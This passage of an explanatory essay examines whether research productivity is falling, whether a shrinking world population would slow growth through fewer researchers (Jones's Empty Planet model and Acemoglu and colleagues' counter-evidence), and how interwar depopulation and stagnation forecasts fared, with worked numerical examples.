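Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, reach a similar conclusion about ideas but propose a different cause for slow growth. According to the Census Bureau's summary, they studied US manufacturers from 1976 to 2018 and found that research raised a firm's productivity by much more at the end of the period than at the beginning. They infer that research results also went out of date faster, because rivals' research had improved too.

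If a firm spends $15 million a year on research and 15% of its useful knowledge becomes obsolete each year, its stock of knowledge settles at 15/0.15 = $100 million. If 30% becomes obsolete each year, the stock settles at $50 million. Ando and colleagues explain that faster obsolescence slows the accumulation of knowledge and so reduces what research adds to productivity growth.

But obsolescence often hurts a firm more than it hurts the economy. If a rival's better engine makes a firm's own engine worthless, the firm loses its investment, but customers get the better engine. The finding therefore explains why firms must keep doing research just to maintain their position more convincingly than it explains slow national growth.

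#### What follows for the remedy

EIG's doubts about AI researchers rest on this patent study. Nathan Goldschlag, who co-wrote it, works at EIG, so the doubts aren't independent support. They also go a little further than the evidence. In the study, patents are still associated with faster growth, so AI researchers who produced more patents should still help, though they wouldn't remove whatever is slowing the rest of growth. If that is weak competition, the remedy is to make it easier for better firms to take customers from worse ones.

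If Ando and colleagues are right, AI could speed up both discovery and obsolescence. Each firm would gain from its own AI researchers but lose from its rivals' AI researchers, so growth might rise less than the number of discoveries does.

Using US patent applications from 1968 to 2019, Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023) estimate that the output of each research worker rose by about 1% a year and that the scarce input was research equipment. They put the elasticity of substitution between equipment and workers at 0.7 to 0.8. A value below 1 means that extra workers are a poor replacement for missing equipment, so a million AI chemists sharing today's laboratories would soon be limited by a lack of equipment.

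Under all three explanations, additional researchers are less valuable than in Bloom and colleagues' account, but still useful. If the results on patents hold up, they also weaken the case for needing so many researchers. A constant population could sustain growth without AI if β is near zero, but nobody in this dispute has shown that it is.

### Whether science has become less disruptive

A separate dispute concerns the kind of work scientists produce. *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk, 2023) uses the CD index, which runs from −1 (consolidating) to 1 (disruptive). Later authors are expected to cite a paper without the work it built on if the paper made that work obsolete, and to cite both if the paper extended it.

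Suppose a paper lists three references. Over the next five years, ten other papers cite it, its references, or both:

- 5 cite the paper but none of its references.
- 2 cite the paper and at least one of its references.
- 3 cite only its references.

The index is the first number minus the second, divided by the total: (5 − 2)/10 = 0.3.

Park, Leahey and Funk applied this measure to 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. The average score of papers fell by 92% to 100% between 1945 and 2010, depending on the field. The average score of patents fell by 79% to 92% between 1980 and 2010. The number of highly disruptive works stayed about the same, even though the total grew enormously. They also found that vocabulary shifted from verbs about making things toward verbs about improving them.

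Vincent Holst and colleagues, writing in Nature in 2026, argue that missing references cause much of this decline. Suppose the database has lost the three references of the paper in the example above. The three papers that cited only those references drop out of the count, and the seven that cite the paper itself all appear to cite none of its references. The missing data alone therefore raises the paper's score from 0.3 to 7/7 = 1, the highest possible.

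Such gaps are more common in records of older work. If 20% of old papers had no recorded references and the rest averaged 0.02, the overall average would be about 0.22. If only 2% of recent papers had no recorded references and the rest still averaged 0.02, the overall average would be about 0.04. The index would have fallen by more than 80% without any change in science.

In their 2026 reply, Park, Leahey and Funk maintain that the decline is real. They had argued earlier that it remains statistically significant after excluding works without recorded references. The change in vocabulary gives some independent support for a decline, since it doesn't depend on reference lists, but the original figures of 90% and more are not a reliable measure of its size.

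Even a real decline would be weak evidence about research productivity. Chips became millions of times denser largely through work that built on earlier work, which the index would score as consolidating. A paper can also overturn a theory without making anyone richer. Fort and colleagues identify breakthrough patents by wording instead of citations. These patents became more common per research dollar while the average patent's CD score fell. Both results can hold because the first counts only breakthrough patents and the second averages all patents.

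Park, Leahey and Funk link the decline to scientists drawing on a narrower range of earlier work. They doubt that a shortage of easy discoveries explains it, because every field would have had to run out of them at a similar pace. If they are right, adding more researchers with the same habits would not reverse the decline.

### What both sides accept

The economists in this dispute agree that research effort has grown much faster than the economy. Alston and Pardey built their own series for the United States and found that productivity growth per unit of research fell by a factor of 38 between 1935 and 2005, almost exactly the decline estimated in the work they were criticizing. Fort and colleagues start from the same divergence. Each percentage point of growth now comes with far more research than it once did, whether because ideas are harder to find, knowledge wears out, or markets make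 poorer use of it.

US wheat breeding gives some idea of what happens when the number of researchers stops growing. Since 1970 the number of breeders has hardly changed, and their budget has risen only modestly. Yields have kept rising by roughly the same number of bushels per acre each year, so the annual percentage gain has shrunk.

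## How far population may fall, and whether growth falls with it

The case for AI assumes that the world's supply of researchers will shrink along with the population, not just stop growing as the number of US wheat breeders has. Most forecasters expect population to peak this century, but they disagree by decades about when. Economists also disagree about how a decline would affect economic growth. In Jones's models it eventually ends growth, while *Baby Busts and Growth Booms* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2026) found that places with fewer births grew faster.

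### When population will peak

The UN expects the world's population to grow from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100, according to Scoop's *UN Projects World Population To Peak Within This Century* (2024). Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (2026) still gave the same forecast in July 2026. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts the chance of a peak before 2100 at 80%, up from about 30% a decade earlier. In 2019, UN demographers expected 10.9 billion people in 2100 and further growth after that, according to the data site Voronoi.

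Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect a much earlier and lower peak of 9.0 billion in 2056, according to a Chinese news report, 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026). They estimate that the world's total fertility rate has dropped to about 2.2 or lower and think humanity is probably below replacement for the first time in its history. A rate of about 2.2 can be below replacement because the replacement rate for the world as a whole is somewhat above 2.1.

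The UN's estimate was 2.3 children per woman in 2024, according to IISD's *Global Population to Peak This Century*, so the UN and Fernández-Villaverde differ by only about a tenth of a child on current birth rates. They differ much more about the future. In the UN's main projection, very low birth rates partly recover. Fernández-Villaverde considers this too optimistic, according to the news site AllMind AI.

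A study by He and Norrick splits the fertility trend since 1950 in each of 236 countries and territories into a part shared by all and a part specific to that place. According to the abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), the shared part peaked in 1978 and the national trends now drive the decline. Of these, 219 point downward and none is leveling off.

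They also explain why birth rates can drop so quickly. Women have whole numbers of children, so the average can change a lot when a few women decide differently. Suppose that of ten women, one has no children, two have one, five have two and two have three, for an average of 1.8. If one of the mothers of two and one of the mothers of three had stayed childless, the average would be 1.3.

Past trends do not prove that fertility will stay low. In their paper's conclusion, reposted by Sawyer in *New Paper* (2026), Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick ask whether birth rates will recover and answer, "We do not know." Their best guess is a small rebound as women who postponed having children catch up. They expect the world's population to peak in 2056, but other forecasters do not expect a peak that early. The US Census Bureau projects about 10.23 billion people in 2060, according to Vesti.az's *Человечество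 пересекло исторический демографический рубеж* (2026), which is over a billion more than the peak Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect.

### How fast a population shrinks

If birth rates stay constant for long enough, the age structure stops changing and each generation is smaller than the last by the same proportion. After t years, the fraction of the population remaining is (F/R)^(t/G), where F is the total fertility rate, R is the replacement rate and G is the number of years between generations.

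Fernández-Villaverde, whom the economics blogger Noah Smith quotes at length, uses this arithmetic to compare two rates that both count as low:

- **At 1.56**, roughly the current US rate, each generation is 76% the size of the last. The population falls by about 0.9% a year, and about 40% of it remains after a century.
- **At 0.75**, close to South Korea's rate, each generation is 37% the size of the last. The population falls by about 3.35% a year, and about 3.5% of it remains after a century.

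His figures imply a replacement rate of 2.05 and generations 30 years apart. With a replacement rate of 2.1, about 37% and 3.2% would remain. The two cases differ greatly under either replacement rate, and a country's fertility can fall a long way toward the lower case within a generation. The US rate was still 2.12 in 2007, according to the Aspen Economic Strategy Group's *Demographic Headwinds* (2026).

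Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick also guess where fertility might settle in different parts of the world. The same formula turns their guesses into rates of decline:

| Where | Total fertility rate | Decline per year | Left after a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very religious societies | 1.8 | 0.4% | 65% |
| Northern Europe | 1.5 | 1.0% | 35% |
| Latin America | 1.2 | 1.8% | 17% |
| East Asia | 1.0 | 2.4% | 9% |

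These figures leave out migration, and the century begins only after the large generations already born have stopped adding to the population. They also assume that every group within a society keeps the same low birth rate, which Hanson doubts. Jones mentions the ultraorthodox in Israel, whose fertility has been above seven children per woman in recent decades. If a million people and their descendants kept up that rate for a century, they would number about 60 million.

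### The Empty Planet result

Jones worked out what would happen to income if the population N shrank permanently at a constant rate η (eta). In his model, everyone produces ideas while working, so the number of people seeking ideas shrinks at the same rate. He left capital out, so income per person grows as fast as technology. Both grow at rate g today.

If ideas do not get harder to find (β = 0 and λ = 1), the calculation is short:

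1. Growth is proportional to population, so after t years it has fallen from g to g × e^(−ηt).
2. Adding up all the growth from now on gives g/η.
3. Income per person therefore levels off at e^(g/η) times its present level.
4. If g and η are both 1%, this is e^1, or about 2.7 times today's income.

If ideas do get harder to find, growth falls for two reasons, because there are fewer people and because each advance makes the next one harder:

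1. After t years, growth is g × e^(−ληt) × (A/A₀)^(−β), where A₀ is today's technology.
2. Solving this equation gives A/A₀ = [1 + (βg/λη) × (1 − e^(−ληt))]^(1/β).
3. As time passes, e^(−ληt) shrinks to zero, so income per person levels off at (1 + βg/λη)^(1/β) times its present level.
4. If g and η are both 1%, with β = 3 and λ = 1, this is 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. With β = 2 and λ = 3/4, which Jones considers equally consistent with the evidence, it is about 1.9.

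Both versions have a ceiling because, as in Hanson's estimate, the total amount of work still to come is finite. If the population shrinks by 1% a year, all future work will equal what today's population would do in 100 years. With λ = 1, income therefore ends up where a constant population would have taken it in a century.

The speed of the decline matters a great deal if ideas do not get harder to find, and much less if they do. Keeping initial growth at 1%, Jones's formulas give these final levels of income, as multiples of today's:

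| Population decline per year | β = 0, λ = 1 | β = 3, λ = 1 | β = 2, λ = 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 7.4 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| 1% | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 2% | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

Jones writes that technology would take 85 to 133 years to get halfway to its ceiling if ideas get harder to find, and about 250 years if they do not. He presents those numbers alongside results for a population decline of 1% a year, but they fit a decline of 0.5%. At 1%, his formulas give 49 to 73 years if ideas get harder to find and 97 years if they do not.

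In the first century, a shrinking population slows growth less than the name "Empty Planet" suggests. With β = 3 and income per person initially growing by 1% a year, income per person rises over 100 years by 83% if the population grows by 1% a year, 59% if it stays constant and 43% if it shrinks by 1% a year. Most of the slowdown in that century comes from ideas getting harder to find and would happen even if births returned to replacement.

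Fewer people might also mean more machines and buildings per person. Jones argues that this would not keep incomes growing, because capital wears out by 3% to 5% or more a year, while he expects populations to shrink by perhaps 1% or less. People would stop replacing surplus capital long before it made them rich. Knowledge might wear out too, as Alston and Pardey think it does in agriculture. Jones notes that living standards would then fall as the population shrank, instead of staying constant.

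### Why waiting too long could matter

Jones then lets parents choose how many children to have. These parents value their descendants but ignore the ideas those descendants will contribute to everyone else, so they have fewer children than would be best for their own family line. Jones compares their choice with the best policy, which takes those ideas into account.

In his main example, the population shrinks by 0.5% a year if nobody intervenes. The best policy, adopted early enough, eventually makes it grow by 1.16% a year, which sustains income growth of 0.43% a year. Under that policy, people would spend 46% of their time raising children instead of 12.5%.

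A society can wait a long time before adopting the best policy. If it does so when TFP growth has fallen to 1%, or even 0.25%, population and income both start growing again and never stop. But if it waits until TFP growth is below about 0.1%, the best policy also ends in the Empty Planet. By then there is so much knowledge and there are so few people that one more child's ideas add almost nothing in percentage terms, too little to justify what people would give up to have many more children. The population eventually shrinks further, which makes the next child's ideas worth even less.

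In the model, a growing population would still revive growth, but by Jones's measure of welfare the benefits would no longer justify the sacrifices. Someone who gave more weight to distant generations might still choose to make them. By his equations, the trap is about 240 years away if TFP is now growing by 1% a year and the population shrinks by 0.5% a year.

The result also depends on how Jones measures welfare. In one variant, well-off people gain less from further increases in income, so ideas are worth less. Under his usual assumptions about research, the best policy then leads to the Empty Planet no matter how early it starts.

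Jones does not present this as a forecast. He writes that automation and AI could improve the search for ideas so much that living standards keep growing while the population shrinks. If AI could stand in for human researchers, it would have to add the equivalent of 1% of them each year to offset a 1% annual decline in their number.

### Places with fewer births grew faster

Acemoglu and colleagues tested the pessimistic view against historical data by comparing birth rates with economic growth that began 20 years later, when the newborns were old enough to work. The delay makes it unlikely that the growth caused the birth rates, though something else could have caused both.

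They measured births per 100 people per year. Worldwide, this rate fell from 3.78 in 1950 to 1.71 in 2025, so a difference of one birth per 100 people is large. They also accounted for each place's initial income and its numbers of younger and older adults.

- **Countries:** across 107 countries, one fewer birth per 100 people in 1950 went with 23 log points (about 26%) more growth in GDP per working-age adult between 1970 and 2020. That is nearly half a percentage point a year.
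- **US local labor markets:** across 722 areas, one fewer birth per 100 people in 1940 went with 15 log points (about 16%) more wage growth between 1960 and 2020.

Countries with lower birth rates ended up with fewer workers, but Acemoglu and colleagues could not detect any loss of total GDP. They think firms short of young workers bought machines to replace them. A birth rate lower by one per 100 people leaves a country with about 16% fewer working-age adults 50 years later. Since labor earns roughly 60% of income, output should drop by about 0.6 × 16 = 9.6%. But total factor productivity (TFP) in such countries rose by about 15 log points over 30 years, which more than offsets this drop.

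Other evidence fits this explanation. Countries with lower birth rates shifted toward high-tech exports, and a larger share of their patents were for computing and communications. Acemoglu and colleagues found little sign that the extra growth came from more women working, more schooling or a faster move out of farming.

#### The test using wartime deaths

Lower birth rates make a population both smaller and older. To separate the two effects, Acemoglu and colleagues compared military and civilian deaths in the Second World War with income per person in 1985 across 31 countries. The military dead were mostly young men, while the civilian dead were people of all ages.

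For each 1% of the prewar population that died in military service, income per person was about 9 log points higher four decades after the war. For each 1% that died as civilians, it was about 4 log points lower, though that estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. The paper concludes that a shortage of young workers raises productivity and that a smaller population by itself does not.

The comparison covers few countries and adjusts only for income before the war, so other events could explain this pattern. Japan lost mostly soldiers and then became a successful exporter, while Poland lost mostly civilians and then had four decades of central planning.

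Even if the conclusion is right, it is less reassuring about a long decline than it looks. When fertility stays low, the ratio of old to young eventually stops rising, but the population keeps shrinking. The benefit that Acemoglu and colleagues attribute to aging would then stop growing, while the harm they attribute to a shrinking population would continue.

### Whether low birth rates caused the growth

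Smith takes the labor-saving idea seriously but doubts that the evidence supports it. When Acemoglu and colleagues account for schooling, urbanization and world region together, the estimate for countries shrinks from 23 log points to 4, with a margin of error several times that size. Smith points out that if the factors they could measure explain so much of the result, factors they left out might explain the rest. He mainly suspects the quality of a country's institutions, which Acemoglu has elsewhere called the main cause of prosperity.

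Smith also objects to the claim that lower birth rates did not reduce total GDP. The estimate is close to zero but so imprecise that one fewer birth per 100 people could have been associated with anything from about 22% less total GDP to 30% more.

The estimate for US labor markets holds up better, falling from 15 log points to 7 but remaining clearly different from zero. Smith suspects that migration may have affected this result. San Francisco and Boston had low birth rates in 1940, and after 1970 they attracted talented people and the industries that employ them. Wages there could have risen for that reason even if labor had never been scarce. Acemoglu and colleagues adjust wages for education, but education does not capture all of a person's skill. A company can also patent a robot in Boston and use it in Gary, Indiana, so the places they compare are not really separate.

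Fernández-Villaverde has a different objection, that the present has no precedent. South Korea now has 0.46 births per 100 people a year, about an eighth of the world average in 1950. A statistical study may treat fertility rates of 1.56 and 0.75 alike as low fertility, but after a century the higher rate leaves 11 times as many people as the lower. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that coming changes are outside the range of their data and could have different effects. They also acknowledge that their evidence for the labor-saving explanation is indirect.

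### Studies that link aging to slower growth

Nicole Maestas, Kathleen Mullen and David Powell studied US states from 1980 to 2010 and reached the opposite conclusion. They used the ages of each state's existing residents to predict how much its population would age, so that later migration would not distort the result. Where the share of people over 60 rose by 10%, GDP per person grew by about 5.5% less over a decade.

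Acemoglu and colleagues reproduced this result, but the effect almost disappeared when they stopped adjusting for each state's mix of industries. When they kept that adjustment but dropped Alaska, Hawaii and Washington, DC, the effect shrank by about a third and was no longer statistically significant.

This shows that the result is fragile, but not that it is wrong, because states with different industries may grow at different rates for reasons unrelated to age. The same adjustment also reduces Acemoglu and colleagues' own estimate of the effect of birth rates on local wages, from about 11 log points to 7 in a version of their study that uses two 30-year periods.

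Fumio Hayashi compared 52 countries that had already completed the shift to long lives and small families. Between 1990 and 2020, a 10% higher ratio of older to younger adults was associated with annual growth in GDP per person that was about 0.35 percentage points lower. Smith reads this as a sign that falling birth rates help countries with large families and harm those where fertility is already below replacement.

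Acemoglu and colleagues replaced the level of that ratio with its change over the period, which they consider the more standard method, and the negative effect disappeared. But Hayashi uses the level on the grounds that young workers do much of the research, so their number affects how fast technology grows. In the idea production function, growth likewise depends on the number of researchers, not on recent changes in that number. The choice of method therefore depends partly on which theory of growth is right.

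### Japan

Japan is often cited as an example of what aging does to an economy, and how well its economy has done depends on the measure. Output per working-age adult rose by 31.9% in Japan between 1998 and 2019, slightly more than the 29.5% in the United States, according to *The Wealth of Working Nations* by Fernández-Villaverde, Gustavo Ventura and Wen Yao. Japan's output per person grew much more slowly because a growing share of its people had retired. In the Hoover Institution's *Economic Growth, De-Population and Macroeconomics*, Fernández-Villaverde says that shrinking workforces will force economists to rethink how they measure performance.

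The gap between output per person and output per worker stops widening once the population's age structure stabilizes, so Japan's slow growth per person does not by itself show that its workers stopped becoming more productive.

Smith dislikes this measure because not all working-age adults work, and he prefers output per hour. The difference matters for Japan, where many more women and older people have taken jobs. Their work raises output per working-age adult even if nobody produces more in an hour, but these gains can't continue once most people who are able to work have jobs.

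Japan may also be a poor guide for other countries. It was already rich when its population began to age, and its fertility has stayed well above South Korea's. *The economics of the baby bust with Jesús Fernández-Villaverde*, from Works in Progress, explains why Japan's decline might be the best case. Many countries with falling birth rates today are much poorer. Thailand's fertility rate is already lower than Europe's, according to Thompson.

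### Why national studies cannot test the supply of ideas

Japan's workers also use software, medicines and machines that people in other countries invented, so Japan's record is weak evidence of what would happen if the whole world had fewer researchers.

Comparing more countries does not solve this problem. Suppose new ideas from around the world add 1% a year to income everywhere, and a country with few births gains another 0.5% a year by automating faster. If the world's researchers became so scarce that new ideas added only 0.2% a year, growth would fall by 0.8 percentage points in both this country and its neighbors. The gap between them would still be 0.5 points, so a study of that gap would give the same result. Acemoglu and colleagues study such gaps, since their method excludes growth that all countries share.

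They nevertheless write that their findings are inconsistent with models in which larger populations drive growth. That criticism is fair for a model in which each country depends on its own inventors, but it doesn't apply to Jones's model, in which ideas cross borders.

Their patent evidence does not fill the gap either, because they measured the *share* of patents in labor-saving fields, which can rise even if the total number of inventions falls. They also expect most of the response to come from adopting technology rather than developing it. One country can raise its productivity for decades by buying machines designed abroad, but the world as a whole has to invent the technology it adopts.

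A worldwide shortage of young workers would still encourage people to invent labor-saving machines. But Smith points out that people are customers as well as workers, so a smaller population also means fewer buyers for each invention. He cites earlier work by Acemoglu and Joshua Linn, who found that faster population growth led to more innovation in medicines. Studies of single countries can miss this effect because firms in a shrinking country can sell to the rest of the world.

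A direct test of the theory that more people produce more ideas would need populations that did not share ideas. Michael Kremer found some in prehistory, when rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from the Old World and from one another. By 1500 the Old World, with the most people, had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas and then Australia. Tasmania had lost some of the technology it started with, and the people of Flinders Island had died out thousands of years earlier. The pattern fits the theory, but it comes from only five places, in societies without printing or laboratories. It also compares large populations with small ones, and nobody has observed what happens to discovery when the population of the whole connected world shrinks for generations.

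## Earlier forecasts of depopulation and stagnation, and how they fared

In the 1930s, many demographers expected the populations of western Europe and North America to start falling within years or decades. The economists John Maynard Keynes and Alvin Hansen warned that this could leave workers and factories idle. Birth rates then rose for about two decades and the economy boomed. Anyone who now predicts that a falling population will end growth has to explain why the same thing won't happen again.

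### Kuczynski's net reproduction rate

Forecasts of decline relied on the net reproduction rate. This is the number of daughters an average woman would have at current birth rates, counting only those who would live through their own childbearing years. When the rate is one, each generation of women replaces itself. Van Bavel (2008), in *Subreplacement Fertility in the West before the Baby Boom*, credits the demographer Robert Kuczynski with popularizing the measure, though not with inventing it.

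Suppose 1,000 women would have 1,800 children at current birth rates. With 105 boys for every 100 girls, about 878 of the children are girls. If 90% of the girls survive to childbearing age, 790 women replace the original 1,000, and the net reproduction rate is 0.79.

The measure alarmed people because it revealed the decline that would follow while populations were still growing. It did so by ignoring the effect of the large generations that were still keeping births above deaths. By the late 1920s it was below one in France, Germany, Sweden and what is now the Czech Republic. By 1936 it was also below one in at least 14 more countries, including England, the United States, Canada and Australia.

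To forecast from a low rate, demographers also had to guess how it would change, and most expected it to keep falling. Van Bavel quotes their reasons from a 1950 summary by the demographer Frank Notestein: small families were spreading from the urban upper classes to everyone else, and contraceptives and middle-class standards of living were spreading too. Alexander Carr-Saunders, a British expert, thought that someone might invent the perfect contraceptive any day. He estimated that England's reproduction rate, already about 25% below replacement, would be about 50% below if couples had only the children they wanted.

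### Charles's projections for England and Wales

Enid Charles, a British statistician, published *The Twilight of Parenthood* in 1934 and reissued it as *The Menace of Under-Population* (1936). Duncan Sandys cited her most extreme projection in the House of Commons in February 1937. According to Hansard (1937), the official record of Parliament, he said that if birth and death rates kept falling, she expected England and Wales to have 35 million people in 30 years and 4.5 million in 100.

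The Population Investigation Committee, an unofficial group of experts, published almost the same figures. It expected a peak of 40.7 million in 1940, according to the Dominion's *British Population* (1937). The Waikato Times' *Declining Population* (1937) printed its numbers for later years, which the table compares with the nearest census:

| Year | Forecast (millions) | Actual (millions) |
|---|---|---|
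| 1960 | 37.4 | 46 |
| 1980 | 28.8 | 50 |
| 2000 | 17.7 | 52 |
| 2020 | 8.4 | 60 |
| 2035 | 4.4 | 62 (in 2026) |

The 1961 figure comes from Vision of Britain's *Statistical Notes*. The 2026 figure is an official projection from the Centre for Social Justice's *"Death Day" marks new era as deaths set to overtake births*. The forecast was about 19% too low after 25 years. For 2026 it implies roughly 6.5 million people, about a tenth of the official projection.

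Charles had also made milder projections of about 19 million and 33.6 million people in 2035, but Sandys and the newspapers repeated the most severe one. Even 33.6 million is little more than half of today's population.

Some officials were more careful. In 1935, a member of Parliament asked what the population would be in 30 years if the birth rate kept changing as it had (Hansard, 1935). It had fallen from 28.0 births per 1,000 people in 1904 to 14.8 in 1934. The Ministry of Health replied that nobody could forecast population that way. Extending the decline in a straight line would have given an absurd rate of 1.6 births per 1,000 people by 1964.

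### The Myrdals and Swedish policy

Alva and Gunnar Myrdal's 1934 book *Kris i befolkningsfrågan* ("Crisis in the Population Question") made falling births a leading political issue in Sweden. In the 1941 English version, which Van Bavel draws on, Alva Myrdal thought parents had fewer children because raising them took money and meant giving up careers and free time. Modern entertainment excluded small children, so mothers had to stay at home with them. She doubted that people were afraid of bringing children into a war, because births had not fallen noticeably faster after 1933, when war became more likely.

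If children cost parents too much, the state can pay more. Sweden set up a population commission in 1935 and over the next few years introduced maternity benefits, loans for newlyweds and free maternity care. It also legalized contraception and, in 1939, stopped employers from dismissing women for marrying or becoming pregnant. The Myrdals saw no conflict between these measures because they wanted parents to have more children by choice.

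Swedish births recovered, but so did births in most Western countries from the late 1930s, including those without such a program, so the recovery is weak evidence that the policies worked. Charles had joked that couples who had to choose between a Ford and a baby usually took the Ford, and had doubted that cash allowances could do much for women with careers.

### Keynes on population and investment

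In *Some Economic Consequences of a Declining Population*, a lecture to the Eugenics Society, Keynes (1937) asked how having fewer people would affect employment. He thought population was a rare case in which people had a "considerable power of seeing into the future." He was virtually certain that Britain's population would soon stop growing or begin to fall.

His argument starts from saving. When people save part of their income, someone else has to borrow and invest it, or total spending falls short and workers lose their jobs. How much new capital businesses want depends on the number of consumers, how much each one consumes and how much capital it takes to produce each unit of consumption. Keynes estimated how much each of these had contributed in Britain between 1860 and 1913:

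1. Population rose by about 50%, living standards by about 60% and capital per unit of output by perhaps 10%.
2. Together these multiplied the capital stock by 1.5 × 1.6 × 1.1 = 2.64, an increase of 164%.
3. With a constant population the multiple would have been 1.6 × 1.1 = 1.76, an increase of 76%.

A constant population would therefore have needed only about 46% as much new capital. Keynes put it at a little more than half, which is closer to the answer if we compare growth rates instead of amounts. He then applied the same reasoning to the future:

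1. At full employment, the British would save between 8% and 15% of their income.
2. The capital stock was worth about four years' income, so investing those savings would increase it by 2% to 4% a year.
3. Living standards had seldom risen by more than 1% a year. With a constant population, and no change in capital per unit of output, the capital stock would need to grow by only 1% a year.
4. Even at the lowest rate of saving, half of the savings would have no use. That is 4% of national income.

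If the population shrank by 1% a year, living standards could grow by 1% a year without any additional capital, and businesses would only replace what wore out.

Keynes was mainly warning that escaping one of Malthus's "devils," overpopulation, might release another, unemployment. He wanted to distribute income more equally, so that people would spend more and save less, and to lower interest rates, so that businesses would use more capital. With those policies, he thought a stationary or slowly declining population could live better than before, and he did not conclude that Britain needed more babies. The Spectator's *Population and Prosperity* (1937) remarked on his optimism.

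### Hansen's secular stagnation

Hansen made a gloomier version of the argument for the United States in December 1938, in his presidential address to the American Economic Association, *Economic Progress and Declining Population Growth* (Hansen, 1939). US output had fallen by more than 25% between 1929 and 1933, and after a strong recovery the economy had slipped back into recession (Andolfatto, 2016, *Alvin Hansen's secular stagnation*). Hansen argued that this was secular stagnation rather than an ordinary slump, with "secular" meaning very long-lasting. He described it as "sick recoveries which die in their infancy" and depressions that feed on themselves.

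Hansen traced investment to three sources: population growth, new territory and resources, and inventions. Before the First World War, output had grown by about 3% a year in western Europe and nearly 4% in the United States, while output per person had grown by about 1.5% in both. Population growth accounted for most of the difference. Capital had grown roughly in step with output, so he attributed about 40% of investment in western Europe and 60% in the United States to population growth.

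Two of the three sources now seemed to be running out. Settlers had occupied the useful land, and US population growth had halved from 16 million in the 1920s to about 8 million in the 1930s. Forecasters expected only about 5 million in the 1940s. The third source was invention, but Hansen thought no new industry as large as railroads or automobiles had emerged in the 1930s. He expected private investment to fall short of what full employment required unless technology advanced faster than it ever had.

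Some people at the time blamed machines for unemployment and wanted a "moratorium on invention." Hansen replied that a moratorium would close the last outlet for investment. His reply resembles today's argument against delaying AI, but he valued inventions because a new industry would put people to work building factories and roads, even if it didn't help anyone make the next discovery.

He was less sure about public spending. He wanted the government to stop national income from falling much below $65 billion a year, but to spend less as income approached $70 billion, because he expected costs to rise quickly above that level. Full employment would have required a national income of about $80 billion.

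### What happened instead

The US population grew by about 19 million in the 1940s, nearly four times what Hansen's forecasters had expected. *Implications of Prospective United States Population Growth in the 1960s* calls this growth "wholly unexpected." More people married, and they married younger. Births climbed further in the 1950s, to more than 4 million a year by the end of the decade.

Van Bavel shows that the baby boom began before peace returned, with birth rates in most of the countries he studied turning upward in the late 1930s or during the war. Demographers were slow to accept the change. In November 1945 the Wanganui Chronicle's *Population of England* (1945) reported a new warning that England and Wales might have only 14 million people within a century if interwar trends continued. Around 1950 most experts still expected births to return to their low prewar rates.

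War ended mass unemployment. The US rate fell from about 15% in 1940 to just over 1% in 1944 as the government spent heavily on weapons and soldiers. This supports Hansen's view that the economy of the 1930s lacked spending, not the ability to produce. But the depression did not return when the government cut its spending steeply after the war. Families wanted houses, cars and schools, and firms invested in the equipment to supply them. Britain built about 300,000 houses in 1957. In the 1937 debate, Ronald Cartland had quoted an estimate, which he did not fully accept, that the country would need only 4,500 new houses a year by then.

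Hansen argued that an economy with little population growth would struggle to invest enough. His forecast was wrong, but the postwar boom is not a clean test of his theory because population growth came back. O'Rourke (2015), in *Economic impossibilities for our grandchildren?*, judges that the theory made sense for the interwar years, though more for Britain than for the United States.

### Why the forecasts failed

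Some couples had only postponed having children. If women have 2.1 children each but the average age at childbirth rises by 0.1 years annually, the total fertility rate drops by 10%, to about 1.9. If the average age later falls at the same pace, the rate rises to about 2.3. Kuczynski's measure, the net reproduction rate, moves in the same way, so forecasters could not use it to tell whether couples had postponed a child or decided against one.

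Postponed births explain only part of the demographers' mistake. Van Bavel points out that in most of the countries he examined, women born around 1900 had too few children over their lifetimes to replace themselves. The demographers were right that these women wanted small families, but wrongly assumed that the next generation would want even smaller ones.

That assumption caused most of the error in the long forecasts. If England's reproduction rate had stayed 25% below replacement, about 38% of the population, or about 15 million people, would have remained after a century, assuming 30-year generations. For the population to fall to the forecast 4.4 million, the rate would have had to keep falling for decades. Rozenberg Quarterly applies a criticism from the biologist Peter Medawar to similar forecasts in Germany, saying that forecasters imagined one number could sum up everything that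 influences whether people have children.

Earlier forecasters also expected too little from medicine and migration. In 1937, when one baby in 20 died before its first birthday, Cartland doubted that the death rate could fall much further. Infant mortality is now about one in 250. The University of Bath's *Fears about falling birthrate in England and Wales are misplaced* notes that the population of England and Wales has kept growing even though fertility has been below 2.1 children per woman since the early 1970s. Immigration is a large part of the reason, but the world as a whole cannot rely on it.

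Population is easier to forecast than most things, as Keynes said, but only for people who are already alive. In 1937 Sandys told the Commons that by 1976 the number of people over 65 would double to 6 million and the number of children under 15 would fall from 10 million to 4 million. His figure for people over 65 was somewhat too low, but his figure for children was wrong by a factor of about three, because those children and many of their parents had not yet been born.

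### What the forecasters got right

The interwar demographers' forecasts look more accurate over a longer period. Van Bavel calls the baby boom a rather small and temporary interruption of a decline that began in the 19th century. Women in England and Wales had 1.41 children on average in 2024, the lowest figure since records began in 1938, according to The Catholic Herald (2025). Current explanations of the decline include many of the causes the interwar writers named, such as women's careers, better contraception and more appealing ways to spend time and money.

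Cartland expected births in England and Wales to stop outnumbering deaths by 1940. Apart from a brief spell in the 1970s, that point has only just arrived, in July 2026 according to the Centre for Social Justice's analysis of official projections. The Financial Times' *The costs of a declining population* (2020) says that Keynes was worrying "a couple of generations too soon." An error of 80 years matters a great deal for judging how urgently the world needs a remedy, but less for an argument about what will happen to discovery over several centuries.

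### Ehrlich's opposite forecast

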